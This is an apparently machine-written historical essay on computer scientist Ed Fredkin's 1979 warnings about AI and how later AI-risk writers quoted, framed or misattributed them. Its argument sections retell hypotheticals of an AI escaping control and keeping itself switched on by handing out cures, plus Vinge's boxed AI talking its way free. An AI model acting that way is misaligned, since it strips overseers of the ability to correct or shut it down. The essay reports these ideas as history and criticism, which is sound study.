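# How later AI risk writers cited Ed Fredkin's early predictions

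## Who Ed Fredkin was and what he said in the 1979 interview

Edward Fredkin (1934–2023) was an American computer scientist who taught at MIT and helped to found digital physics, the view that the universe is fundamentally a computation. In the 1970s he told the writer Pamela McCorduck that machines would eventually think far faster and better than people, that people would find it very hard to keep such machines as servants, and that he could not get his colleagues to worry about this. McCorduck published his remarks in her 1979 history of artificial intelligence. Since 2013, writers on AI risk (the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe or escapes human control) have quoted these remarks as an early warning.

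Fredkin had no degree. He left the California Institute of Technology in his second year, "prior to being thrown out", as he put it in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Ed Fredkin* (2006). He joined the Air Force in 1954 and qualified as a fighter pilot, but asthma soon grounded him. In 1956 the Air Force sent him to MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to help test SAGE, a computer system for directing air defence. The test was delayed by a year, and he spent the time learning to program, when there were only a few hundred programmers in the world. This account comes from *Programmer of the Universe*, a memorial essay by Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer who knew Fredkin for forty years. Wolfram warns that at least one of Fredkin's claims about his own early work was almost certainly wrong.

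After the Air Force, Fredkin worked on time-sharing, which lets several people use one computer at once, and got to know John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research. He also started a company that built machines for reading photographic film into computers. It went public in January 1969, making him worth more than $10 million on paper. MIT hired him as a visiting professor in 1968 and then made him a full professor with tenure. He directed Project MAC, the MIT computing laboratory, from 1971 to 1974, according to *Edward Fredkin, MIT professor and Project MAC luminary, dies at 88*, an obituary from MIT CSAIL, the laboratory's successor.

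Fredkin was close to AI research but did not lead any of it. Wolfram does not think he was very central to the intellectual work around Project MAC. Still, he was interested in AI, and in 1980 his foundation offered a prize for the first computer to beat a world chess champion. He also thought about other kinds of catastrophe. In 1970, when he thought a third world war might be imminent, he bought a Caribbean island that he assumed fallout would not reach.

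### How McCorduck came to record him

McCorduck had studied the humanities and had been around AI since 1960, when the field was only a few years old. She tracked down papers for *Computers and Thought*, an early anthology by Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman. In her memoir, *This Could Be Important*, McCorduck (2019) recalls an afternoon at Stanford in 1965 when a visiting Soviet computer scientist, Andrei Yershov, used a teletype to try Doctor, a program that imitated a therapist. Yershov knew he was typing to a computer, but he began telling it his worries about his wife and children while McCorduck and the graduate students tried not to stare. She writes that she thought about it for the rest of her life.

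McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* (1979) is a fourteen-chapter history of artificial intelligence (AI), from the artificial minds of legend to the research of the 1970s. The closing part covers ethics and the future. In "Can a Made-Up Mind Be Moral?" (from page 305), McCorduck asks whether anyone can really create AI and whether anyone should. She also reviews *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), an attack on AI researchers by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computing professor at MIT. In the last chapter, "Forging the Gods" (from page 329), she speculates about where the field was heading. Fredkin's remarks touch on both ethics and the future, and he answers Weizenbaum by name.

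*The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Rosamund Powell, 2023) examines how AI researchers of the 1970s saw their social responsibilities. Powell counts McCorduck among the insider historians who tended to celebrate the field's pioneers. Fredkin's remarks don't fit that description well, since he spent much of them complaining about the pioneers.

The interview was printed in 1979 but took place earlier. The quotations below follow a transcription posted online in 2013. It groups the remarks by theme, marks cuts with ellipses and gives no page numbers, so the steps here may be in a different order from those in McCorduck's book.

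### The argument of the interview

Fredkin asked McCorduck to picture two artificial intelligences, Sam and George, standing next to each other so that they can exchange data very quickly. A person walks up, knocks on Sam and asks what the two are talking about. Sam replies "Things in general", because "there'll be no way for him to tell you". In the second or two that the question takes, Sam has probably said more to George than all the people who ever lived have said. Sam need not be hostile or secretive to answer this way, since the conversation is too big to report. Fredkin concluded that people and machines would hardly communicate unless the machines "condescend to talk to us about something that interests us".

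His numbers are illustrations and are inconsistent with one another. In two seconds, a machine that talked a million times faster than a person would say as much as one person talking non-stop for about 23 days, which is far less than everyone who ever lived has said. Elsewhere in the interview he compresses tens of thousands of years of human progress into hours, a speed-up of roughly ten million times.

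Fredkin then turned from speed to control, saying that eventually "no matter what we do there'll be artificial intelligences with independent goals". He gives no reason for this in the transcription, and he went on to soften it, saying there might be a way to postpone such machines or even avoid them, but "I don't know". He followed this directly with his famous line, that a machine "a million times smarter than you" would be "very hard" to keep as a slave, which is a weaker claim than saying it is impossible. His reasoning, as far as it goes, is that a large enough gap in ability leads to a loss of command. The gap is a problem only if the machine has independent goals, since an owner would have nothing to fear from a far more capable machine whose only goals were the owner's.

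Fredkin argued that falling hardware prices could eventually let one person build such a machine. He said that five dollars now bought a better machine than five million dollars had bought twenty years before. That is a fall by a factor of a million, or one halving of the price every year. If the trend went on, a paper boy would one day be able to buy the necessary machine with a month's savings. (Fredkin told the Computer History Museum that he delivered newspapers himself at sixteen and made several hundred dollars a month.) Then "some mad genius, some Newton-like person, even a kid working by himself" could develop AI in private, drawing on what others had published. This assumes that the main thing missing is an idea, and that one gifted person with a cheap computer could supply it. Fredkin's only argument for that was the comparison with Newton.

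If Fredkin was right, a ban on AI research would not work. He said governments could not license computers. They might stop the research only if they made every use of electricity a capital offence, worldwide and at once, because its dependence on big, government-funded laboratories was "only a temporary phase". He said that what Weizenbaum wanted amounted to "bringing time to a halt".

McCarthy, more optimistically, proposed asking an artificial intelligence what people ought to do. Fredkin objected that this "presumes the good guys have it first". He also said that people could not count on switching the machine off. A machine that smart could make sure nobody pulled the plug, "regardless of its real motives", for instance by handing out "a few tidbits, like the cure for this and that". He did not explain the mechanism, but his example suggests persuasion, since people receiving cures would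 have a reason to leave the machine running.

Fredkin also said that the Russians were working on AI "like crazy", not because they were evil but because they too could see that some mad scientist in the mountains of Ecuador might develop it first. He thought only another AI could detect such a secret project, so society's means of protection were "the very same things we're protecting ourselves against". Fredkin treated this as a reason to continue the research, and it is one if the detecting machines are themselves under control. His own remarks about slaves and plugs give reason to doubt that they would be.

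Fredkin thought the danger could also come from a respected institution. Once artificial intelligences started getting smart, he said, they would be "very smart very fast", and whoever housed them might suddenly gain immense power. His example was the AI laboratory at Stanford. He feared that the laboratory, rather than the United States, might take over the world. This is a little at odds with his lone genius scenario, since Stanford is the kind of big institution he expected to lose its monopoly. But in both scenarios, a handful of people end up with a machine that nobody else can match.

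Fredkin said that he could not persuade anyone else in the field to worry in this way. Some colleagues granted that he was right but added that "it would be a great disservice to the world to mention all this". Others told him to wait until artificial intelligence was more obviously on its way. He thought that by then it would be too late, a view that depends on his claim about speed. If machines went from dull to brilliant in hours, people would have no time to act once the danger was plain. His colleagues' advice would be much more sensible if progress took decades.

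There is independent evidence that AI researchers of the period put the subject off. Powell reconstructs a meeting on Lake Como in June 1972, where ten men, most of them AI researchers, discussed the social implications of machine intelligence. McCarthy was there, but Fredkin was not. McCarthy declared it "too early to speculate". The group still listed risks, including loss of control over systems too complex to understand, help for political megalomaniacs, and cut-throat international competition. A questionnaire for the participants also covered the danger of an eventual machine take-over. They then signed a cautious conclusion that committed nobody to further work. Powell argues that it was disingenuous to say it was too early, and that threats to research funding were part of the motive. Fredkin had a private fortune, which may have made him freer to speak, although the laboratory he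 had directed depended on government money.

So his complaint is too sweeping about what his colleagues thought. Minsky, whom McCorduck quotes later in the same chapter, told her that a certain number of people should be worrying about whether AI would turn out to be a huge disaster. But the complaint fits Powell's evidence well as a description of what they were prepared to do about it or say in public.

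Readers can easily miss Fredkin's conclusion when a writer quotes his remarks about the slave or the plug out of context. He did not want the research to stop. He thought it was "possible but not probable unless a lot of people are consciously trying" to avoid disaster that humanity would survive the dangers it had created, including nuclear and biological ones. He said the one useless response was to refuse to work on AI, because someone, somewhere, would do it. He wanted people to be reasonable about how AI came about and to work on it "in a way that promises to be best for all of society" rather than for a single mad genius. He said there were ways to reduce the danger, but the transcribed passages do not list them or name a laboratory, treaty or other institution for carrying them out.

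### What I. J. Good had already published

The statistician Irving John Good published some of these ideas fourteen years before McCorduck's book. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens by declaring that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever, which is close to what later writers call superintelligence. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition Vernor Vinge quotes in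 *Technological Singularity*. Powell notes that Good also raised the possibility that the human race would become redundant.

Good's paper thus contained the gulf between machine and human ability, the sudden rise and the worry about control. Good also explained that an intelligence explosion would come from machines designing better machines. In the transcribed passages, Fredkin says that machines will get very smart very fast, but he does not mention this cause.

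Fredkin's clearest addition concerns Good's condition that the machine be docile. Good only stated the condition, while Fredkin asked whether anyone could expect it to hold, thought it very unlikely, and explained why the obvious remedy of switching the machine off might fail. The Sam and George example is also largely his. Good did compare machines with people on speed, but the comparison in organism.earth's collection of quotations from Irving John Good is modest, with the machine ahead in routine calculation and the human ahead in imagination. Nothing in these passages from Good matches Fredkin's questions about who builds the machine, which cover the paper boy's computer, the futility of a ban, the secret project in Ecuador and the sudden power of one laboratory.

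These points add to Good's, and others may have made some of them earlier. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had published on the moral consequences of automation in 1960. It is also unclear whether Fredkin had read Good's paper. It was among the readings for the Lake Como meeting, which his friend McCarthy attended, but Fredkin does not mention it in the transcribed remarks. He may not have needed it, because in 1963, two years before it appeared, he published a survey of time-sharing whose main text, according to Wolfram, ends with a vision of AI taking over from humans.

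## Where later writers quoted Fredkin and how they framed him

### Kurzweil

In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2005) argues that exponential progress in computing is leading to a singularity, a supposed point after which machine-driven change outruns human understanding or control. He sets the date at 2045. Kurzweil quotes Fredkin at length as a physicist, on the nature of information and the energy that computers need, although Fredkin's remarks to McCorduck would have suited the book's theme.

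Kurzweil's passage on information contains a long quotation in which Fredkin explains digital physics. It comes from Robert Wright's magazine profile *Did the Universe Just Happen?* (1988), which Kurzweil credits in his endnotes. Wright says in his own voice that Fredkin's "informational viewpoint" covers three great questions, about life, thought and the universe, but Kurzweil prints a version of that sentence as if Fredkin had spoken it. This misattribution does little harm, but Kurzweil's cuts matter more. One ellipsis omits a paragraph in which Wright reports that Fredkin "believes strongly that intelligence can be mechanized without limit". The next omits Fredkin's own caution that not everything is best viewed as information. As a result, Fredkin seems more sweeping about physics in Kurzweil's version than in Wright's profile, and he expresses no view on the future of AI.

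Kurzweil's main argument depends on Fredkin's work on reversible computing. One objection to endless growth in computing is that the machines would use too much power and get too hot. Ordinary computers discard information, and Rolf Landauer of IBM showed in 1961 that erasing information unavoidably releases heat. A computer that kept its intermediate results, and could therefore run backwards, would avoid releasing that heat. Fredkin designed logic gates that work this way and showed that engineers could in principle build a general-purpose computer from them. Kurzweil concludes that computation has no minimum energy requirement, apart from the energy for reading out answers and correcting errors. He estimates that a kilogram of suitably organised matter could perform 10^42 calculations a second without much heat, about ten trillion times the capacity of all human brains together.

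In the same chapter Kurzweil writes that electronic circuits are already more than a million times faster than neurons. Fredkin had used the same figure when he told McCorduck how hard it would be to keep a much smarter machine as a slave, but Kurzweil doesn't mention the remark there. It would have fitted badly with his conclusion that people will merge with their machines, so that after 2045 "ours will still be a human civilization". Fredkin assumed that people and machines would stay separate and that one side would have to be in charge.

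It is unclear whether Kurzweil knew the 1979 interview. He had already written about Fredkin's view of information in a 1990 book. He cites much newer work on the dangers of AI, including 2001 papers by the AI risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. In the prologue to his earlier book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicts, without mentioning Fredkin, that people will stop being the most intelligent beings on the planet within a century.

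### Writers on AI risk, 2012 to 2015

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran a research group on AI risk, searched for the kind of statement Fredkin had made. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) lists new ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe from 1863, when Samuel Butler called for the destruction of every machine, to 1993. The timeline includes novels and a play, and research assistants helped him with it. It omits Fredkin, going from a 1977 novel about a self-improving program to something Good wrote in 1982.

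Muehlhauser wanted only ideas that were both significant and new, so he might have left Fredkin out even if he had known of him. The remark about pulling the plug, for instance, was not new, since Good had explained in 1970 why people could not rely on switching the machine off. Good wrote that the machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. His account is fuller than Fredkin's "few tidbits" and appeared nine years before McCorduck's book.

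Fredkin has a better claim to have anticipated two of the later entries. For 1993, Muehlhauser quotes the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who argued that people could not keep a superintelligence locked up. Vinge asked readers to imagine being prisoners whose masters thought a million times more slowly than they did. The prisoners, he wrote, would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set them free. Fredkin had described a machine doing much the same thing with offers of cures fourteen years earlier. For 1988, Muehlhauser quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who argued that society should press ahead with intelligent machines despite the threat they posed, because a more capable society could deal better with viruses, asteroids and other dangers. Fredkin had already told McCorduck that society would need AI for its own protection, but the danger he had in mind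 was a secret AI project, so the two arguments only partly overlap.

Good wrote in 1970 that he hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980, and he proposed an association for the purpose. In McCorduck's book, published a year before that deadline, Fredkin says he cannot get anyone in the field to worry. *History of AI Risk Thought*, an article by pedrochaves and other contributors on the research site Alignment Forum, mentions Good's hope and adds that the discussion never happened. It omits Fredkin, though his complaint would have supported the point. Muehlhauser's series also omits him, but the article drew on that series, so the two omissions are not independent.

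Fredkin's interview probably did little to shape the ideas of the people who now quote it. They got the argument from Good, Vinge and others, and found Fredkin afterwards. Some may have read McCorduck's book earlier, though, and a timeline is weak evidence about what any one person had read.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, pointed out the passages in *Machines Who Think* to the person who posted the transcription in July 2013. The transcriber sorted Fredkin's remarks under five headings: speed of thought, whether advanced AIs will share our goals, basement AI, the risk of bad guys getting AI first, and trying to raise awareness of AI risks. None of these phrases appears in the remarks.

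Some of the headings are harmless. "Basement AI" is slang for AI that a lone amateur builds outside any institution, and Fredkin did describe a kid working alone in private, though he didn't mention a basement. The heading about goals changes his meaning more. Fredkin said it was hard to keep a machine with independent goals as a slave. He was talking about control, and an independent machine could still share its owners' goals, just as an independent colleague can. Whether machines will share human goals was a central question for AI risk writers in the 2010s, and the heading makes Fredkin's remark look like an answer to it. The passage closest to those writers' concerns is about a machine that prevents its own shutdown "regardless of its real motives". The transcriber put it under the heading about bad guys, where anyone skimming the headings would miss it.

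The cuts also come in awkward places. One ellipsis comes straight after "artificial intelligences with independent goals", where a reader would look for Fredkin's reason for expecting such goals. Another follows "regardless of its real motives", just before the example of the cures. The sentence about the paper boy begins with "One day" in square brackets, which are the transcriber's words. If Fredkin said when he expected that day to come, the transcription omits it. Any criticism that he gave no reasons or dates would first need to be checked against the 1979 book.

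Fredkin is missing from another well-known list, *AI Researchers On AI Risk* by the blogger Scott Alexander (2015), which came out two years after the transcription. Alexander was answering articles which claimed that Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and other outsiders feared AI while the people who built it did not. He listed a dozen names, among them Stuart Russell, Shane Legg, Turing and Good, and included only prestigious researchers in AI and machine learning who had made several strong statements on the subject. Fredkin had been a full professor at MIT, but he had done little AI research and the 1979 interview is a single statement, so he probably would not have qualified. Richard Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning who did make the list, sounds very like Fredkin. He had said in a talk that "if we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries".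 This goes further than Fredkin, who said only that the slavery would be hard to maintain.

Muehlhauser eventually wrote about Fredkin in a post titled "Fredkin on AI risk in 1979". He later published *Minsky on AI risk in the 80s and 90s*, which he presents as a follow-up to both Alexander's list and the Fredkin post, so it dates from late May 2015 at the earliest. He introduces Minsky there as "another AI scientist" who had long been thinking about AI risk. The description fits the people on Alexander's list, but it is generous to Fredkin, whom Wolfram did not consider central even to the work around Project MAC.

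Fredkin's remarks also compare poorly with Minsky's. In a 1983 afterword that Muehlhauser quotes, Minsky explains how a machine might come to put its own goals first. He says people will be tempted to design programs that make themselves more powerful, partly to avoid working out what they themselves want, and that a small piece of careless design in such a machine would be enough to cause the problem. In the transcribed remarks, Fredkin says that machines will have independent goals but doesn't explain how those goals would arise.

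### The obituaries of 2023

In a *New York Times* obituary quoted by MIT News, Alex Williams called Fredkin "a pioneer in artificial intelligence and a maverick theorist". MIT CSAIL also described him as a trailblazer in AI, cellular automata (grids of cells that change state by a simple rule) and digital physics. MIT News's extract from David Chandler's obituary in *Nature* instead focuses on the universe as a kind of computer, and Kurzweil had also presented Fredkin through this idea.

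Williams quoted an interview that the *New York Times* itself had published in 1977, two years before McCorduck's book. In it, Fredkin said that building a machine that thinks better than people would take both engineering and science, and that the engineering already existed. He said nobody would have to understand everything about human beings first: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly."

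Fredkin claims here that such a machine is feasible, and he does not mention any danger in it. He argues by analogy that engineers got aircraft off the ground without fully understanding birds, so they might get machines to think without fully understanding people. This is enough to answer the objection that a complete theory of the human mind must come first. It is weaker evidence that the goal is near, because aircraft builders could tell when they had succeeded, and thinking better than a person is a much vaguer target than staying in the air.

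In *Remembering Ed Fredkin*, Philip Greenspun (2023) took the quotation as optimism about AI. Greenspun had met Fredkin while an undergraduate at MIT, and around 1980 he had argued to him that AI research was pointless because the computers of the day were far too weak. Against that background "optimistic" is a fair word, but it describes only Fredkin's view of whether people could build the machine. He could be confident about that and still gloomy about what would follow, as he was with McCorduck. His worry in fact depended on that confidence, because if he had agreed with Greenspun, he would have had little reason to bother his colleagues about machines with independent goals.

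The feathers comparison could support a warning that engineers who build a thinking machine without understanding thought may end up with a machine they don't understand and might find hard to control. Fredkin does not draw that conclusion in the lines that Williams quotes, so the 1979 interview is a better source for his worries.

### What an early warning can prove

Alexander was responding to the sweeping claim that real AI researchers were not worried, which a short list of worried researchers is enough to refute. Fredkin's interview also refutes the claim that the worry is new, or that it began with philosophers and internet forums. He was a computer scientist who had run a major laboratory, and he was expressing this worry in the 1970s.

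It is much harder to conclude from this that the worry is right. One problem is selection. When Muehlhauser published his timeline, a reader complained that he was creating a "cherry picked set", because most qualified people were sceptical. Muehlhauser asked for examples of criticism from before 1993, and the reader replied that nobody criticises an idea until it becomes popular. That reply has some force, because researchers who thought the danger too remote to discuss had little reason to publish on it, and those at Lake Como in 1972 signed a cautious conclusion. A historian could collect every early warning and still not know how many informed people had considered the danger and dismissed it. Surveys are better at measuring that. Alexander cites one from 2014 in which AI researchers gave, on average, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, though he warns that people who took the idea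 seriously may have been more likely to respond.

Muehlhauser's more interesting defence of his timeline was that it might help show how often people reach these conclusions independently. A worry that several people reach on their own counts for more than one they all took from the same person. Fredkin is a doubtful example of independence, because he was close to McCarthy and Minsky, and Good's paper had been circulating among AI researchers for years.

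Fredkin's standing as an insider also supports some of his claims more than others. He knew computers and their prices extremely well, so his view that hardware would become cheap deserves weight. His view that a superior machine would escape its owners could not be based on experience, because no such machine existed.

It also doesn't help much that his colleagues ignored him. Fredkin was used to being alone in his views. Wright quotes him as feeling, about physics, like "the only person with eyes in a world where everyone's blind". Minsky and the physicist Richard Feynman both admired him, but neither ever came to believe, as he did, that the universe is a computer. But Fredkin was right about reversible computing when almost everyone, including Landauer, thought he must be wrong. He may not have been the first, since Kurzweil credits Charles Bennett of IBM with the result in 1973, the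 year before Fredkin began the sabbatical during which, by Wright's account, he found his own proof. The question was settled by a design that anyone could check, an imaginary computer made of perfectly hard billiard balls that recovers its own history when it runs backwards. Fredkin had nothing comparable to show McCorduck about machines and their goals.

A defender of the old warnings can reply that their age is a strength. Fredkin made his argument before modern AI existed, so it cannot rest on the technical details of modern systems. Because it mentions no particular kind of program, a critic cannot refute it by pointing out that today's systems work differently from those of the 1970s.

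But we also cannot tell from an argument without technical details whether a real system fits it. Fredkin's expectation of a leap within hours, for instance, is a factual claim about how AI develops. Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) discuss this kind of issue with Garfinkel, an Oxford researcher, in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. They consider what happens if progress is smooth, and the "brain in a box" scenario, in which one very capable system appears abruptly in a world that has nothing else like it. Fredkin's picture of the Stanford laboratory with immense power "all of a sudden" is one such scenario. If progress is gradual and many groups share in it, this part of his argument is much weaker.

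The remark about the plug depends less on speed. Muehlhauser cites the engineer Eric Drexler, who recalled a conversation in about 1990 in which Minsky observed that a machine trying to play perfect chess might adopt the subgoal of turning the resources of the universe into computers. The same reasoning applies to any sufficiently capable machine that pursues a goal single-mindedly, whatever the goal and whatever the machine is made of, and it extends easily to staying switched on. Fredkin's phrase "regardless of its real motives" suggests that he had noticed something similar. People can find out whether a particular AI system pursues goals in that way only by studying the system.

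## Lines credited to Fredkin on doubtful or conflicting evidence

### Keeping people as pets

In her 2019 memoir, McCorduck credits Fredkin with a remark that does not appear in the transcribed passages of the 1979 interview. She writes that more than forty years earlier he said he expected mature AIs to find humans dull, and that "maybe they'd keep us as pets". She does not put this in quotation marks or give a source. Her own book came out forty years before the memoir, so she was probably thinking of her conversations with him for it.

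The first half of the remark fits the interview, in which Fredkin doubted that machines would have much to say to people. The pets come after a dash, and it is unclear whether Fredkin mentioned them or McCorduck added them to explain what he meant. The transcription has gaps, so the line may be in the 1979 book. Unless it is found there, the earliest known source for Fredkin's version is a paraphrase from four decades later.

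A much older source credits the line to Marvin Minsky. In November 1970 *Life* magazine ran Brad Darrach's report *Shaky, the first electronic person*, about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. (Its builders spelled the name Shakey.) Darrach interviewed Minsky at Project MAC about what might happen if computers ran the economy or the nuclear defences. Minsky told him that once computers got control, people might never get it back and would survive at the machines' sufferance, and added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

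In Minsky's version, becoming pets is the good outcome after people have lost control, whereas in Fredkin's, as McCorduck remembers it, the trouble is that people are boring. She compares it with the 2013 film *Her*, in which the AIs never revolt but lose interest in humans and leave.

Minsky's version also warrants caution. Darrach's article is best known for another quotation, in which Minsky predicts a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. A few months later it would be a genius, and a few months after that its powers would be "incalculable". No such machine existed when the eight years ran out in 1978. Other researchers told Darrach that Minsky's timetable might be wishful, though many of them suggested fifteen years, which was also far too short.

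Minsky later maintained that *Life* had misquoted him. Darrach's carelessness elsewhere makes this easier to believe. He calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and reports getting gooseflesh when he realised the robot was thinking the same thing he was. But people usually cite Minsky's objection against the forecast, and neither the objection nor Darrach's carelessness shows that Minsky never made the remark about pets.

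The evidence for who said the pets line is conflicting. The earlier printed source credits Minsky, but he disputed the reporting. A writer who knew Fredkin credited him from memory. Both men may have said it. They were colleagues at MIT, and Fredkin was talking in similar terms at the time. In a 1971 film, according to the log published as Historic Films' *Computers* (1971), he said that machines able to think and to design new machines might be "the next step in evolution on this planet", perhaps a new species. The year before, Darrach had asked Minsky whether evolution in circuitry had replaced evolution in protoplasm, and Minsky had answered, "And why not?" A joke about pets could easily have gone round such a group without anyone tracking who made it first.

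A writer who cites the 1970s article for the line should credit Minsky and mention that he complained about it. Anyone who credits Fredkin should say that the attribution comes from McCorduck's recollection.

### Three great events

Fredkin did rank artificial intelligence with the creation of the universe and the appearance of life, in a 54-second clip from the BBC's archive, *Scientist, Edward Fredkin on historic significance of AI; 1982* (1982). The clip is dated 21 March 1982, and its file name suggests that it comes from *Horizon*, the BBC's science series. Fredkin lists "three great events in a sort of history". The creation of the universe is "obviously the biggest and most important event", and the arrival of life is another major one. The third, which he thinks is "equal in importance", is the appearance of artificial intelligence, which he describes as a very different kind of life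 with possibilities for intellectual achievement that people can hardly imagine.

*Turing's Prophecy* (Kurzweil, 2001), the text of a talk Kurzweil first gave in June 1995, opens with a longer version in different wording. In this version, Fredkin says that humans are okay and that he is glad to be one, but that they are not the world's best ditch diggers and cannot lift as much as a crane. He mentions John Henry, the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam hammer, and says that people now face an "intellectual steam hammer". He says that intellectuals feel threatened by it, but "they needn't be". He then lists "three events of equal importance".

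Kurzweil gives no source for the quotation, which contains six ellipses. It also differs from the BBC clip in how Fredkin ranks the three events. In the clip, he puts the creation of the universe first, so when he calls AI "equal in importance" he presumably means equal to life. In Kurzweil's version, all three events are equal, and Fredkin says drily that the creation of the universe was "a fairly important event".

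The longer version is still probably genuine. In both versions, Fredkin calls life an organising principle and goes through the events in the same order, as someone would when repeating a well-practised set piece. Kurzweil's wording remains untraced. Its chatty tone would suit an interview, and McCorduck's 1979 book is an obvious place to look. The transcribed passages do not include it, but the transcriber was collecting remarks about risk and may well have skipped it. If it is in that book, the saying is older than the BBC clip, and Kurzweil knew at least part of McCorduck's material on Fredkin ten years before he published *The Singularity Is Near*.

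Fredkin isn't warning about AI in either version. In the clip he talks about how important AI is, and an event can be important without being dangerous. In Kurzweil's version he tries to reassure people with a comparison to cranes, but the argument is not very good. People accept cranes partly because a crane does what its operator wants. The comparison might comfort someone whose pride is hurt, but it doesn't apply to machines with independent goals, which worried Fredkin in the 1979 interview.

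### The tank story

Writers on AI risk have often told a story that Fredkin claimed as his, but they usually don't mention him. In the story, researchers train a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to pick out photographs with tanks. It seems to work well. Then someone notices that all the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all the others on cloudy days, and that the network has learned to recognise the weather. The moral is that a machine can learn something different from what its makers intended and still pass their tests.

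In an email that its recipient posted online, Fredkin wrote that the story "comes from me". He remembered a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, which would put it around the 1960s. Someone there presented a paper on training a random net, an early kind of neural network, to detect tanks in a picture of a field. After the talk, Fredkin stood up in the audience and said that the picture with the tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day, and the picture of the same field without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the net had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

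It was a good objection, because training of this kind rewards a network for right answers, whatever features of the picture it uses to reach them. If every bright picture has tanks and every dim one has none, a network can get a perfect score by measuring brightness, which is far easier than recognising a tank. To find out whether the network had learned to detect tanks or brightness, the speaker would have needed pictures of tanks under cloud and of an empty field in sunshine.

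Fredkin does not say whether anyone tried this or how the speaker replied. He remembered a suggestion about what the net might have learned, which writers now retell as a discovery. Even if he remembered the meeting perfectly, his email does not support the claim that a network really was fooled by the weather.

It is also fairly weak evidence about who started the story. Fredkin did not name the speaker, the paper or the year, and he was recalling one question at one meeting about fifty years later. Wolfram's warning about Fredkin's accounts of his own early work applies here too. Even if Fredkin remembered his question accurately, someone else could have raised the same objection to similar work, since anyone who sees the pictures side by side can notice the difference in light.

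Gwern Branwen collected many versions of the story and found that they contradict one another, as versions of an urban legend tend to do. Branwen concluded that the events in the usual telling probably never happened and that the story likely began with Fredkin's question. That seems the best available explanation, but its main link still relies on Fredkin's memory, so his credit for the story is plausible but unconfirmed. Networks do sometimes learn accidental features of their training pictures, but a writer making that point would do better to cite a documented case.

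### A forecast by L. Stephen Coles

A 1975 forecast by L. Stephen Coles, a mathematician at the Stanford Research Institute, would be easy to credit to Fredkin by mistake. That spring, a Caltech magazine printed excerpts from talks by both men at a robotics workshop, in Fredkin and Coles's *Speaking . . . Robotics* (1975). Fredkin's excerpt is about household robots. In the other, headed "Fourth Revolution", Coles predicted that in 50 to 100 years an intelligent computer would be able to communicate with people in "a respectable subset of natural language".

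The magazine put each speaker's name at the end of his excerpt, so Fredkin's name comes directly above the heading of Coles's talk, where a hurried reader could mistake it for the byline. The reader would not notice the mistake from the content either, because Coles expected future computers to have "their own autonomous internal objectives", which sounds much like the independent goals in the 1979 interview.

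Coles, however, added that the objectives would depend on "how they've been programmed", a condition missing from Fredkin's transcribed remarks. Coles was also more interested in self-awareness than in control. He argued that Copernicus, Darwin and Freud had each taken away one of humanity's claims to be unique, and that a robot that used the word "I" properly would take away another. He admitted that he was taking a risk in treating this use of the word as both necessary and sufficient for self-awareness.

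The household robot is certainly Fredkin's idea. In the 1975 excerpt, he says it should deal with a burglar by crouching in a dark corner and barking ferociously. According to the log of the 1971 film, he also presents a household robot there that barks like a dog. The log at one point gives his name as "Edwin Frekin", with a query about the spelling.

Crediting Fredkin with Coles's forecast would distort his record on timing. Fredkin's own forecasts on that page extend no more than about thirty years ahead, while Coles's range runs from 2025 to 2075. Computers were conversing fluently with people shortly before 2025, so the mistake would make Fredkin look like a more cautious and luckier forecaster than he was.

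### Why the credit is hard to keep straight

Darrach's article had already attributed much of what Fredkin told McCorduck to Minsky. Minsky expected the first machine with human intelligence to educate itself "with fantastic speed". He worried about the Russians, who he thought were about three years behind. He said of the Pentagon officials who funded AI research, "I have warned them again and again". Darrach also credits "the men at Project MAC" with the idea that a computer able to program computers would soon lead to one able to design a better computer, and so on indefinitely. Fredkin was at MIT by then and may have been one of these men, but Darrach does not mention him.

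Minsky and Fredkin agreed on so much that the details of a remark are a better guide than its theme to which of them made it. For example, both thought that people could not rely on switching a dangerous machine off, but for different reasons. Minsky told Darrach that cutting off a system that ran a country's defences or economy would be like cutting off the country's food supply, and would leave the United States at the mercy of the Russians. Fredkin's machine keeps itself running by handing out cures. A quotation that mentions the food supply is therefore probably Minsky's, and one that mentions cures is probably Fredkin's. The line about pets has no such detail, which is partly why it could belong to either man.

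McCorduck's account of the pets remark and Fredkin's account of the tanks remark are both recollections of something said around half a lifetime earlier. People often remember the gist of a conversation for that long, but they rarely remember the exact words or have a reliable idea of who else was saying the same thing. Both accounts are worth reporting as recollections, but neither can support a direct quotation from the time.

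Kurzweil's passage, by contrast, has quotation marks but no source. A writer who copies the three events from him also copies his six cuts and the claim that all three are equal, and cannot check either against what Fredkin said. The BBC clip is the better version to quote, although it is shorter and less funny.

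## How Fredkin's predictions on timing held up

Fredkin gave no dates for most of his predictions about AI. The main exceptions, mostly about household robots, come from the 1975 Caltech talk printed in *Speaking . . . Robotics*. Elsewhere he described a trend in computer prices, which anyone can check, and predicted what would happen once machines became smart, without saying when that would be.

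### The household robot

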